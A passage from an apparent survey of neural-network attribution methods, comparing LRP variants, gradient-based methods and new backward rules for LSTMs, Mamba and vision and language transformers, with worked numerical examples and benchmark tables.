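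Ismail and colleagues didn't test LRP with the signal-take-all rule in either study, so their results don't show that its attributions fade in the same way. LRP with this rule shouldn't lose relevance where a tanh levels off. But it divides the cell state's relevance in proportion to each input's contribution, so an early input's share shrinks as the forget gates reduce that contribution, as it should.

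### Mamba and the rules of MambaLRP

State-space models are recurrent networks with a simpler memory. Mamba, the best-known selective one, updates its state by

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ and yₜ = Cₜhₜ

A state-space model has no tanh between steps. If its matrices A, B and C were fixed, the output would be linear in the input sequence, and gradient times input would divide the output exactly among the inputs. But Mamba computes all three from the current input, which lets it keep some words and drop others. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) identifies three places where gradient times input fails to conserve the output, and changes the backward rule at each.

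- **SiLU.** At x = 2, SiLU gives 1.76 but gradient times input gives 2.18. They hold the gate σ(x) constant, which brings the total back to 1.76.
- **The state update.** They hold Aₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ constant, so that the backward pass sees an ordinary linear recurrence.
- **The output gate.** Each Mamba block multiplies the result of its recurrence by SiLU(Linear(x)), and the relevance doubles as in 2 · 3. They halve the backward signal, so each factor gets 3 instead of 6.

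Detaching the relevant quantities in the forward code implements all three changes. Computing gradient times input then takes about as long as it would without them.

To test faithfulness, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed inputs in order of relevance, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant. The score is the area between the two curves of the class logit, so higher is better. With a vision version of Mamba on ImageNet photographs, gradient times input scored −0.02, about the same as random. Integrated gradients scored 1.22, the better of two attention-based methods 2.68, and MambaLRP 4.72. The next table shows the effect of changing one of the rules, on that model and on a Mamba language model that classifies film reviews.

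| Backward rules | Film reviews | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All three changes | 1.98 | 4.72 |
| SiLU left unchanged | 1.94 | 4.62 |
| Output gate left to count twice | 1.72 | 4.02 |
| Output gate held constant | 1.58 | 3.59 |
| A, B and C not held constant | 0.58 | 0.14 |

The state update matters most by far. More surprisingly, holding the output gate constant does worse here than halving, although this signal-take-all rule clearly worked best on LSTMs. It even does worse than leaving the double counting in place, which doesn't conserve relevance as the signal-take-all rule does.

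The difference between the two kinds of gate probably explains the reversal. An LSTM gate is a sigmoid between 0 and 1 that scales a signal down. Mamba's output gate has no upper limit and can be negative, so it can carry content, and a rule that assigns it no relevance discards that content. Halving also changes only the size of the gradient at the product, not its direction, which is why Rezaei Jafari and colleagues prefer it.

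They also used MambaLRP to study memory over long texts. A small Mamba model continued 127 documents of up to 8,192 tokens. Most relevance went to the last few tokens, but the ten most relevant tokens included some from throughout the text. When the model completed a sentence with the year 1972, for example, MambaLRP marked earlier dates as relevant. Scores can therefore reach far back in a recurrent model, but without a known correct attribution, nobody can tell whether the early tokens received enough relevance.

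### MambaLIFT

MambaLRP treats Aₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ as constants, so it can't show what the selection of inputs contributed. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, give these quantities a share. Like DeepLIFT, their method explains the difference between the logit for an image and the logit for a reference image. If a and b change from a⁰ and b⁰ by Δa and Δb, the factor a receives

b⁰Δa + ½ΔaΔb

and b receives the same with the roles swapped. For 2 · 3 with a reference of 1 · 1, the product rises by 5, of which a gets 2 and b gets 3. With a reference of zero, both get 3, which is MambaLRP's halving rule. For the product of three factors in Mamba's state update, each pair's joint change is split in two and the joint change of all three in thirds.

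Kakati and Puhan compared the methods on VMamba, which scans an image in four directions, using 1,000 photographs reserved for the final test. When they replaced pixels with the mean colour, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 against 3.88 for MambaLRP on the smaller model and 3.81 against 3.72 on the larger one. With a blurred copy instead, the advantage nearly disappeared, and by their preset criteria MambaLIFT was no worse on the smaller model and equivalent on the larger. MambaLIFT took 8.7 seconds per image on the smaller model, against 0.06 for MambaLRP, partly because it used higher numerical precision and four references. These versions of VMamba have no output gate, so the comparison provides no new evidence about halving at that gate.

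The rule used in the convolutional layers mattered more. In both methods, it gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the unit's output. Without it, MambaLRP's score on the smaller model fell from 3.85 to 1.89 in the tuning data, and MambaLIFT's fell from 4.10 to 2.79. Much of the success of both methods on VMamba therefore comes from how they treat its convolutions.

MambaLIFT's scores add up to the logit difference almost perfectly, while MambaLRP's scores missed the logit by a median of 31% on the smaller model, mainly because biases and normalisation shifts absorb relevance. Kakati and Puhan show that conserving the total does not determine the individual scores. Assigning the joint changes to whichever factor changes last also conserves the total, but the resulting maps had a rank correlation of only about 0.83 to 0.85 with the originals. The choice of reference had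 a larger effect, with a correlation of 0.11 between maps made with a black reference and maps made with a mean-colour reference.

They also checked the shares against interventions by resetting one part of the computation to its reference value and measuring the change in the logit. Relevance and effect had a correlation of 0.29 for the content entering the state and −0.11 for the memory carried between steps. With noise references, MambaLIFT assigned 30% of the logit difference to memory, but cutting the memory everywhere raised the logit on average.

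## What stops these methods from working on transformers

Like the recurrent networks above, a standard transformer has no pooling switches and usually no ReLUs, so the steps of deconvolution and guided backpropagation that act on those parts cannot be run. A transformer also mixes distant positions in almost every layer, while a convolutional layer keeps the backward signal close to where it started. The remaining steps still run, but the argument for interpreting their results no longer holds.

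### Patches, tokens and missing switches

ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, splits a 224 × 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. A linear layer turns the 768 colour values of each patch into a token vector. This layer is a convolution whose filters move 16 pixels at a time, so both methods can pass a signal back through it using the transposed filters, as in a convolutional network.

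The result is less likely to resemble the photograph, though, because the copying effect depends on a ReLU that selects the filters matching each patch, and no ReLU follows the patch layer of ViT-B/16. Every filter contributes at every patch, with a positive or negative coefficient, so the sum isn't biased towards resembling the patch.

The patches also don't overlap, so each pixel gets a single estimate, without the averaging that probably reduces noise in convolutional networks. Neighbouring pixels on opposite sides of a patch border get their scores from different token vectors, so the patch grid can show up in the map.

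Unpooling is impossible in ViT-B/16, which keeps the same number of tokens from the first block to the last and never takes a maximum. Some newer vision transformers, such as Swin, shrink the grid, but *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) writes all the common ways of shrinking it as one linear map applied to a group of neighbouring tokens. Such a map combines the tokens without selecting a maximum, so there is no position for a switch to record. A record of which ReLUs were active can replace the switches, but a transformer with GELU lacks that record too.

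### Attention and skip connections

Each block of ViT-B/16 normalises its token vectors twice, before the attention layer and before the small fully connected network. Zeiler and Fergus left contrast normalisation out of their backward path, but their network had only a few such layers, while ViT-B/16 has 24 across its twelve blocks. Normalised vectors also contain many negative entries, so deconvolution's reason for deleting negative signals doesn't apply.

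If a program holds the attention weights aᵢⱼ constant, the transpose of an attention layer sends Σᵢ aᵢⱼ sᵢ back to value vector j, where sᵢ is the signal at output i. Suppose token 1 attends to three tokens with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A signal of 1 at token 1 then sends 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 back to those tokens, wherever they lie in the image. A signal that crosses two 3 × 3 convolutions can reach only a 5 × 5 area. Convolutions therefore confine a unit's picture to one region whatever their weights, while in a transformer any such limit depends on the attention weights.

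The attention weights also depend on the input, so the true derivative includes a path through the comparison between tokens. Deconvolution has no rule for that path. A program can drop it, as in the example, or follow the ordinary gradient along it. Both are reasonable extensions of the method, but they give different maps.

Every transformer block also adds its output to its input vectors. A signal can travel back along these skip connections from the last block to the patches without crossing an activation function, so the guided rule never removes negative signals on this path. ResNet-50 has skip connections too, but a ReLU follows each addition, so the guided rule acts on every path.

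This is true even of a transformer with ReLUs, such as the original 2017 model. Guided backpropagation's rule applies there, but it filters only the part of the signal that passes through the fully connected networks. The maps can therefore include paths that are not positive all the way up, which the method is meant to exclude.

### Smooth activations

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* defines both backward rules only for units with a ReLU. Anyone who wants a guided rule for GELU has to invent one, and the details of that rule matter because of GELU's shape.

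GELU's output reaches its minimum of about −0.17 when its input is near −0.75, and rises back towards zero as the input becomes more negative. Its slope is therefore negative below that point. At an input of −1 the slope is −0.083, so a signal changes sign as it passes back through the unit. The result depends on whether the program sets negative signals to zero before or after multiplying by the slope.

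| Signal from above, at z = −1 | Delete negatives before | Delete negatives after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.083 |

The two versions keep opposite evidence. With ReLU, the order makes no difference because the slope is always 0 or 1. Adding guided backpropagation's forward test, z > 0, would delete the signal in both versions, but the rule would exclude a unit that passes −0.16 to the next layer.

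Some language models use SwiGLU, which multiplies a gated branch by a second branch computed from the same input. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) lists it among the operations that disturb gradients in transformers. SwiGLU also causes another problem for guided backpropagation, because no single value shows whether the unit was on.

### Measurements of guided backpropagation without ReLU

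In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) compared 17 attribution methods, including guided backpropagation, using 20 metrics and 50 inputs for each combination of network and dataset. Their image networks included a vision transformer, DeiT, whose GELUs they kept. For faithfulness, guided backpropagation ranked fifth of 17 methods on DeiT and tied for eighth of 14 on the two convolutional networks. The plain gradient tied for eleventh in both rankings.

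It is unclear whether the fifth place counts in guided backpropagation's favor, because Klein and colleagues don't explain what their guided rule did at a GELU. Their code builds on Captum, which returns the plain gradient when it finds no ReLU modules. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation ranked differently, but this could happen even if the underlying gradients were the same. By default, Captum gives absolute values for the plain gradient and signed values for guided backpropagation, and Klein and colleagues kept only positive scores. The scores that ranked fifth may therefore be the plain gradient with its negative values removed.

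A convolutional network with GELU would be a cleaner test, because only the activation function would differ from the setting the method was made for. Such networks are easy to train. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reports that replacing ReLU with GELU in a convolutional network left accuracy unchanged at 80.6%. Its final design has a single GELU in each block. Comparing guided maps from the ReLU and GELU versions would show how much the method depends on ReLU.

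There seems to be no published comparison of this kind, or any other measurement of guided backpropagation on a convolutional network with GELU. Klein and colleagues replaced GELU with ReLU before training their convolutional networks. The closest case is the object detector EfficientDet-D0, which uses SiLU and on which guided backpropagation behaved like the plain gradient.

### Why gradient times input no longer adds up

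Gradient times input has no special rule for ReLU, so it runs on a transformer unchanged, but its scores no longer add up to the output.

In a ReLU network without biases, they do add up, because doubling the input doubles the output. Every weighted sum doubles, and every ReLU stays on or off as before. The same holds for any positive factor c, so f(cx) = c · f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to c, and then setting c = 1, gives

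Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = f(x)

The left side is the sum of the gradient-times-input scores. The argument still holds with pooling, because doubling the values also doubles their maximum or average. Batch normalisation, which is common in convolutional networks, uses stored constants after training, so it acts as a linear layer with a bias. Mehri and colleagues show that if each bias also gets a score, equal to its value times its derivative, the total again equals the output.

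Layer normalisation prevents gradient times input from dividing the output among the inputs, because the layer's output doesn't depend on the scale of its input. The vector (1, 3) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so the layer returns (−1, 1). The vector (2, 6) has mean 4 and standard deviation 2, so the layer returns (−1, 1) again. Since f(cx) = f(x) for positive c, the derivative with respect to c is zero. At c = 1, this derivative equals the sum of the gradient-times-input scores, so the scores sum to zero even though the second output is 1.

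With only two entries, each score is zero too. With longer vectors, individual scores can be nonzero. For (1, 2, 6), the third output is 1.39, and the three inputs get scores of 0.044, −0.110 and 0.066, which add up to zero. In practice the layer adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, so the total is only approximately zero. If that constant is 0.00001, the total for (1, 3) is about 0.00001.

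The other parts of the block cause smaller errors. At an input of 1, SiLU outputs 0.731 but has a slope of 0.928, so gradient times input gives 0.928, 27% too much. At an input of −1, gradient times input gives −0.072, while SiLU outputs −0.269.

In attention, doubling the input doubles the value vectors but quadruples the scores that determine the attention weights. For example, if two tokens are the numbers 1 and 2, and each serves as its own query, key and value, the second token attends to the two with weights 0.12 and 0.88, which gives an output of 1.88. Gradient times input adds up to 2.30, which is more than the output. This is a mild form of the double counting that affects gates in an LSTM.

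These errors don't cancel predictably. Just before the last normalisation layer of ViT-B/16, the total attribution is close to zero whatever the logit is. At the pixels it can take other values, because skip connections carry unnormalised vectors past the earlier layers and biases and position vectors don't scale with the pixel values.

The failure is hard to see in an attribution map. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar and colleagues applied transformer versions of LRP to five networks with shrinking token grids, using the plain gradient rule wherever no LRP rule existed. Relevance either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew to several times the correct total. The maps still located objects well, because scores that add up to zero still have a highest point. Corrected backward rules, including LibraGrad's, make the total equal the output again.

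### Methods that run on any differentiable network

The plain gradient keeps its meaning on a transformer, because its definition doesn't refer to any type of layer. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over N copies of the input with random noise added:

SmoothGradᵢ(x) = (1/N) Σₙ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x + noiseₙ)

Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an input removes fluctuations that appear at that exact input but not at its neighbours. This requires one gradient per copy. Myana and colleagues use 50 copies with 10% noise.

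With a reference input x′, the formula for integrated gradients is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The variable α runs along the straight line from the reference (α = 0) to the input (α = 1). Because the integral adds up every change along the line, the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′) for any smooth function. For SiLU with an input of 1 and a reference of 0, the method returns 0.731, which equals the change in output. The method therefore gives scores with the correct sum without changing any backward rule.

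Software replaces the integral with a sum over separate points, and layer normalisation can make this approximation fail. Suppose the layer acts directly on (1, 3), with a reference of (0, 0) and a constant of 0.00001 added to the variance. The second output jumps from 0 to 0.95 in the first hundredth of the path and then hardly changes. With 50 evenly spaced points at α = 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 1, the scores add up to about 0.03 instead of 1. In a real transformer, the jump is less abrupt because biases and position vectors keep the token vectors from being zero, even for a black image. Comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(x′) is a quick way to check the approximation. Mehri and colleagues use 50 points per map and Myana and colleagues use 200, with one gradient per point.

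Occlusion runs the network once for every covered region. If a language model's prompt has 1,000 tokens, covering them one at a time takes 1,000 runs to explain a single output. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) consider such methods economically infeasible for large models.

### How they perform on vision transformers

The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues from August 2026 compares these methods on the same 1,000 photographs. The table shows results for the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. "Hits" is the share of photographs in which the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box around the object. "Instability" is the largest change in the map under small changes to the photograph, so lower is better. The times are averages over eight networks.

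| Method | Hits, ResNet-50 | Hits, ViT-B/16 | Instability, ResNet-50 | Instability, ViT-B/16 | Time per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 2.69 | 32 ms |
| Gradient × input | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 3.29 | 22 ms |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 21 ms |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 480 ms |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 11,011 ms |

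A random point lands in the object's bounding box 61% of the time, because the objects are large. On ViT-B/16, the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients do barely better than that. SmoothGrad does best, but its running time is hard to believe, since averaging many gradients can't take less computation than calculating one.

The box usually includes some background, so Nishankar and colleagues also measured the share of the total score that falls within the object's exact outline. For the plain gradient, this share drops from 0.44 on ResNet-50 to 0.30 on ViT-B/16, and for SmoothGrad it drops from 0.46 to 0.40. A map with random scores would get 0.18, so the gradient maps of ViT-B/16 contain some information about where the object is, even when their highest-scoring pixel is almost useless.

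Limiting how far attention reaches doesn't restore the old performance. Swin restricts attention to small windows, but the plain gradient scores only 0.62 hits on it. The plain gradient scores 0.90 on MobileViT, which alternates convolution with transformer layers. This suggests that convolution helps, though the networks also differ in size and other aspects of design.

The evidence that these methods are faithful to the network is weaker than the evidence that they locate the object. Mehri and colleagues ran a removal test on ViT-B and measured how much its accuracy fell. Averaged over four datasets, integrated gradients scored 36.6 and gradient times input 37.0, against 26.9 for a random order (higher is better). Integrated gradients, which used 50 gradients, therefore did no better than gradient times input, which used one. The model's attention weights scored 43.1, although they don't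 depend on the class. Achtibat and colleagues conclude that neither SmoothGrad nor integrated gradients overcomes the noise in the gradients of large transformers.

Myana and colleagues ranked the two averaging methods differently. In their removal test, a lower score means a better map. On ViT-Base, integrated gradients scored 0.65 and SmoothGrad 0.80. Integrated gradients also did better on their other two transformers and on all three convolutional networks. SmoothGrad's smooth maps are good at placing one peak on a large object, which is what the table above measures, but a removal test depends on how the map ranks all the pixels.

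The removal scores were higher on transformers than on ResNet101, where integrated gradients scored 0.39. That doesn't prove the maps are worse, because a transformer can stay confident when much of the image is missing, and then even a perfect map would get a high score. Nishankar and colleagues had the same problem with a test that correlates attribution scores with changes in the output. The test could not tell any of the methods apart on any network.

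Researchers also disagree about whether rankings of attribution methods carry over from convolutional networks. Klein and colleagues found only small differences between architectures for most methods. Nishankar and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.35 between the rankings on different networks, and 0.17 between ResNet-50 and a transformer with a simplified form of attention. The choice of networks explains part of the disagreement, because the only image transformer Klein and colleagues tested was DeiT, a close relative of ViT-B/16. Rankings also would not reveal that all the methods get worse on transformers by a similar amount, because their order would stay the same.

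### Language models

In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) tested attribution on two translation transformers, Marian-MT and mBART. They scored how much each source word contributed to each translated word, then fed the scores into the attention layers of a smaller, untrained model. If the scores describe how the large model translates, they should help the smaller model produce the same translation.

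In translation from German, French and Arabic into English, attention weights gave some of the largest improvements. The plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients gave smaller and less consistent ones. Multiplying gradients by activations inside the network, rather than by the input, was among the best methods, so gradients can still be useful here.

The test favours attention, though, because the small model receives every map through its own attention layers. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained a separate transformer to predict the maps, and the maps it predicted most accurately also helped the small model most. A map could therefore do well because a transformer can easily use it, even if another map describes the large model's computation more accurately.

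## Backward rules built for transformers

Gradient times input attributions don't sum to a transformer's output because many layers multiply or divide one input-dependent quantity by another. Most repairs hold one of the two quantities constant in the backward pass. Doing this everywhere makes the network a linear function of its input plus some constants, so the attributions sum to the output minus the constants' contribution. LRP did the same for LSTMs by assigning all the relevance of a product to the signal and none to the gate.

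Ali and colleagues (2022) introduced this step for attention and normalisation and called it conservative propagation. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) replaced the attention rule, and LibraGrad (Mehri et al., 2024) collected rules for all common layers. The methods treat most layers the same way and differ mainly in how they handle attention. In the formulas below, const(·) marks values that the backward pass treats as fixed. In PyTorch, calling `detach` does this without changing the network's output.

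### Normalisation

The rule for layer normalisation holds the divisor constant and lets the signal pass through everything else:

y = (x − μ) / const(√(σ² + ε))

For the earlier vector (1, 2, 6), the third output is 1.39, but the scores from ordinary gradient times input add up to zero. With the divisor fixed at 2.16, the scores are −0.154, −0.309 and 1.852, and they add up to 1.39. The first two scores are negative because raising either entry raises the mean, which the layer subtracts from the third entry.

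Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, credit this rule to Ali and colleagues. AttnLRP instead uses an identity rule, which assigns each output entry's relevance to the same entry of the input, so the third entry would get all of the 1.39. The two rules give the same result for RMSNorm, a variant that doesn't subtract the mean and is common in language models.

Both rules ignore how the entries affect the divisor. A very large entry increases the divisor and so shrinks every other output of the layer, but neither rule scores it for this effect.

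A program has to apply the rule at every normalisation layer, because one missed layer can force the total relevance to zero. Nishankar and colleagues had this problem while building HiLRP, their version of LRP for vision transformers that shrink the token grid. The model library timm defines its own subclasses of the standard normalisation layers, and a patch applied to the parent class doesn't change them. The program doesn't crash and the map still looks normal, as also happens when Captum finds no ReLU modules. HiLRP therefore checks every normalisation layer and stops if one runs without the rule.

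### Smooth activations and gated branches

GELU and SiLU multiply their input by a gate, and the rule holds the gate constant:

GELU: y = x · const(Φ(x))

SiLU: y = x · const(σ(x))

At an input of 1, GELU outputs 0.841. Gradient times input gives a score of 1.083, while the rule gives 0.841. At an input of −1, GELU outputs −0.159, but gradient times input gives +0.083 because GELU's slope is negative there. The rule instead multiplies the backward signal by 0.159, so the signal keeps its sign and the score again matches the output. For a ReLU, the rule would be ordinary backpropagation, because the gate is 0 or 1 and its derivative is zero almost everywhere.

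The rule treats the gate as fixed, although changing the input also changes the gate. Suppose the input of 1 is the sum of two contributions, 3 and −2. With the gate fixed at 0.841, their scores are 2.52 and −1.68, so removing the −2 should raise the output by 1.68. The output would actually rise by 2.15, because the gate would increase to almost 1.

SwiGLU multiplies two branches, and each branch can carry content. LibraGrad and RelP give each branch half of the relevance, as MambaLRP does at Mamba's output gate. Mehri and colleagues prove that any two shares a and b conserve the total if a + b = 1 and each branch conserves its own total, so the equal split is a convention. If one branch doesn't conserve its total, they give it a share of zero. LibraGrad does this for the attention weights, because the softmax that produces them doesn't conserve relevance.

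### One attention head under two rules

An attention head computes scores mⱼ by comparing one token's query with each token's key. The softmax turns these scores into weights aⱼ that sum to one, and the output is Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is the value of token j.

Early attempts used standard LRP rules throughout. According to Achtibat and colleagues, two of these, from 2017 and 2021, could become numerically unstable at the softmax and did not conserve relevance when two matrices were multiplied. Ali and colleagues avoided the problem by stopping relevance at the attention weights:

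o = Σⱼ const(aⱼ) · vⱼ

AttnLRP splits the relevance of each product aⱼvⱼ equally between the weight and the value. It then passes the weights' half back through the softmax. Its rule there comes from a first-order Taylor expansion, a linear approximation of the softmax at the current scores:

R(mⱼ) = mⱼ · (R(aⱼ) − aⱼ · Σₖ R(aₖ))

Each score mⱼ is itself a product of a query and a key, so AttnLRP splits its relevance in half once more.

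In the earlier head, the two tokens are the numbers 1 and 2, and each token is its own query, key and value. For the second token, the comparison scores are 2 · 1 = 2 and 2 · 2 = 4, the weights are 0.119 and 0.881, and the output is 1.881.

With the weights held constant, token 1 gets 0.119 · 1 = 0.119 and token 2 gets 0.881 · 2 = 1.762.

AttnLRP gives the values half of those amounts, 0.060 and 0.881, and gives the attention weights the other half, 0.940 in total. At the softmax, the first comparison score gets 2 · (0.060 − 0.119 · 0.940) = −0.105, and the second gets 4 · (0.881 − 0.881 · 0.940) = 0.210. Each of these is split equally between the query and the key.

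| Relevance received by | Weights held constant | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 as value | 0.119 | 0.060 |
| Token 1 as key | 0 | −0.052 |
| Token 2 as value | 1.762 | 0.881 |
| Token 2 as key | 0 | 0.105 |
| Token 2 as query | 0 | 0.052 |
| Sum | 1.881 | 1.045 |

Token 1's share of the total falls from 6.3% to 0.7% under AttnLRP. Its key gets a negative score because attention to token 1 takes weight away from token 2, which has the larger value. This sharpens the contrast between the tokens, but the scores add up to only 56% of the output. All the loss occurs at the softmax, where 0.940 goes in and 0.105 comes out. The difference goes to the constant term of the Taylor expansion, which is not assigned to any token.

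### Why a token was attended to

Holding the attention weights constant leaves out the information that determined them. In the prompt "Ann lives in Rome and Ben lives in Oslo. Ben lives in", a head at the last word might copy "Oslo" because its query contains information about Ben. If the second sentence were about Ann, the head would copy "Rome". The second "Ben" therefore decides the answer, but the value-only rule gives it no score through this head's query. It can get a score only by other routes, such as skip connections that also carry its information to the output.

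If we set the query in the two-token head to 0 and leave the keys and values unchanged, both attention weights become 0.5 and the output falls by 0.38, from 1.881 to 1.5. Yet the value-only rule gives the query a score of zero, and AttnLRP gives it 0.052.

Unlike the value-only rule, AttnLRP sends relevance to queries and keys, so it can score units inside the attention computation. But these relevance scores are hard to interpret. The softmax depends only on the differences between the comparison scores, so subtracting 3 from both leaves the weights and the output unchanged. The relevance still changes, from −0.105 and 0.210 to 0.052 and 0.052, so the first token's comparison score now seems to have supported the output instead of opposing it.

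Nishankar and colleagues measured how much relevance is lost in real networks. In their ablation, AttnLRP's softmax rule kept 0.29 of the relevance, compared with 0.82 for the value-only rule. They call the AttnLRP map a "contrast-enhanced heuristic". But on ViT-B, the softmax rule located objects better despite a conservation error more than twice as large. HiLRP uses the value-only rule by default, despite its lower localisation score.

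### Linear layers and shrinking token grids

For ordinary weighted sums, the basic LRP rule is gradient times input, and it is noisy at the pixels. HiLRP uses the γ-rule, which gives positive weights extra influence:

Rⱼ = Σᵢ [aⱼ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ aₖ(wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺)] · Rᵢ

Here aⱼ is the activation of input j, and w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. For the earlier neuron, with contributions of 6 and −2 and a relevance of 2, the basic rule gives the inputs 3 and −1. With HiLRP's setting of γ = 0.25, the first contribution counts as 7.5, and the inputs get 2.73 and −0.73. A larger γ gives cleaner maps but risks making them less sensitive to the class, because the scores approach 2 and 0, the result of the positive-only rule, whose maps hardly depend on the class.

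Nishankar and colleagues describe the γ-rule as favouring positive contributions, but the formula favours positive weights. The two are the same only when activations are non-negative, and many activations are negative after normalisation. For example, an activation of −2 with a weight of 3 contributes −6, and the rule changes this to −7.5, which strengthens the evidence against the output.

HiLRP sorts every operation in a vision transformer into four types: linear maps, products of two input-dependent factors, normalisations or gates, and rearrangements of values. Each type has one rule. If every step conserves relevance, so does the whole chain, and a new architecture that uses only these types needs no new derivation. Swin's patch merging, for example, joins the vectors of four neighbouring tokens, which is a rearrangement, and multiplies the result by a matrix, which is a linear map.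 The existing rules cover both steps, whereas Mamba's state update would need a fifth rule.

### How much relevance reaches the pixels

Nishankar and colleagues also ran HiLRP on the five networks where AttnLRP, using plain gradients where it lacked rules, had lost or inflated relevance. The table shows the sum of the pixel scores divided by the logit, a ratio that should be 1, and the share of 100 photographs in which the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object.

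| Network | Sum, AttnLRP | Sum, HiLRP | Hits, AttnLRP | Hits, HiLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

HiLRP's totals are better than zero, but on EfficientViT-B1 the pixels account for only 13% of the logit. Nishankar and colleagues claim exact conservation only for the token vectors inside the network, and attribute the loss at the pixels to the γ-rule in the first convolutional layers. They also write that conservation holds for every value of γ, but report elsewhere that relevance on EfficientViT-B2 grows sharply as γ approaches zero.

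The hits are weak evidence too, because the objects are large and centred. A blob fixed at the centre of every image beat every attribution method on two other localisation measures. A better test compared the attributions with Shapley values. A segment's Shapley value is its average effect on the output when the image's segments are added one by one in random order. On 50 images, HiLRP's rank correlation with these values was 0.53 on Swin-T, 0.53 on PVT-v2 and 0.42 on EfficientViT-B2. Integrated gradients reached 0.19, 0.28 and 0.28, and SmoothGrad 0.31, 0.26 and 0.32. The uncertainty was about 0.06 either way, so HiLRP's lead over both is probably real.

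They also ran the test with random weights and report that HiLRP's maps depend on what the network has learned. That makes HiLRP an exception among the newer methods covered here.

### Conservation helps less than expected

Mehri and colleagues used their removal test on ViT-B to check whether restoring conservation improves the ranking of image regions. Higher scores are better, and a random order scored 26.9.

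LibraGrad's rules raised gradient times input's score only from 37.0 to 38.1. On one of the four datasets, a collection of X-rays, the score fell from 25.5 to 21.6, so the improvement isn't universal, contrary to the paper's claim. AttnLRP scored higher, at 40.6, although it conserves less. Ali and colleagues' version of LRP, which holds the attention weights and the divisor constant as LibraGrad does, scored 33.9. LibraGrad's lead of about four points over that version may come from its rule for GELU or from other details of the implementations.

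The large gain came from combining the rules with FullGrad+, which computes gradient times input at every layer and adds up the resulting maps and the scores of the biases. It scored 48.1 with the ordinary gradient and 62.8 with LibraGrad's rules. But adding up the layers breaks the conservation that the rules restore. In a network without biases, each layer's scores add up to the output, so a sum over twelve layers would be twelve times the output. The method also assigns each token's score to that token's own patch, even deep in the network, where attention has already mixed in information from other patches.

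So correct totals don't guarantee a good ranking. The backward rules improve the signal at each layer, and a method that uses many layers benefits most. Mehri and colleagues also show that in photographs with two animals, LibraGrad highlights a different animal for each class. These are selected examples, but they test whether a map depends on the class, which guided backpropagation gets wrong.

### Predicting the effect of a component in a language model

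In a language model, researchers can check attribution scores for internal components by changing the components directly. Activation patching runs the model on one prompt, replaces one component's activation with its value on another prompt, and measures the change in the output. This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

estimated effect = (activation on the other prompt − activation on this prompt) · gradient

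Rezaei Jafari and colleagues introduced relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient in attribution patching with the factor that LRP would multiply the activation by. Both methods need two forward passes and one backward pass.

They tested it with 100 pairs of prompts of the form "Then, Ben and Ann went to the park. Ben gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Ann". The second prompt in each pair swaps the roles of the two names. The output was the difference between the two names' logits. They measured how well each estimate correlated with activation patching in eight models, from the 70-million-parameter Pythia to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.

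RelP did better overall, most clearly for the token vectors carried between layers and for the outputs of the fully connected networks (MLPs). For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.956 for RelP, compared with 0.006 for the ordinary gradient. This is much stronger evidence than a readable heatmap, because activation patching measures what the component does. But a few components with very large effects can dominate this kind of correlation, so RelP may still rank the small effects incorrectly.

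The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. The value-only rule could be part of the reason in implementations that use it, because it gives no score to a head that only changes where later heads attend. In another test, on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, RelP found sets of components about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, with less computation.

### A ranking learned by gradient descent

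All of these rules are designed by hand. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, instead learn the scores by gradient descent. Their method gives each component H a score s_H. At every training step it draws a random number k, the number of components to keep, and computes a mask:

α_H = σ(s_H + c_k), with c_k chosen so that the α_H add up to k

For example, scores of 2, 0 and −2 give masks of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when k = 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 when k = 2. A component with a mask near 1 keeps its activation, and one with a mask near 0 takes its activation from another prompt. Training adjusts the scores so that the model still gives the original answer. Because k changes at every step, the same scores have to work for both small and large sets of components.

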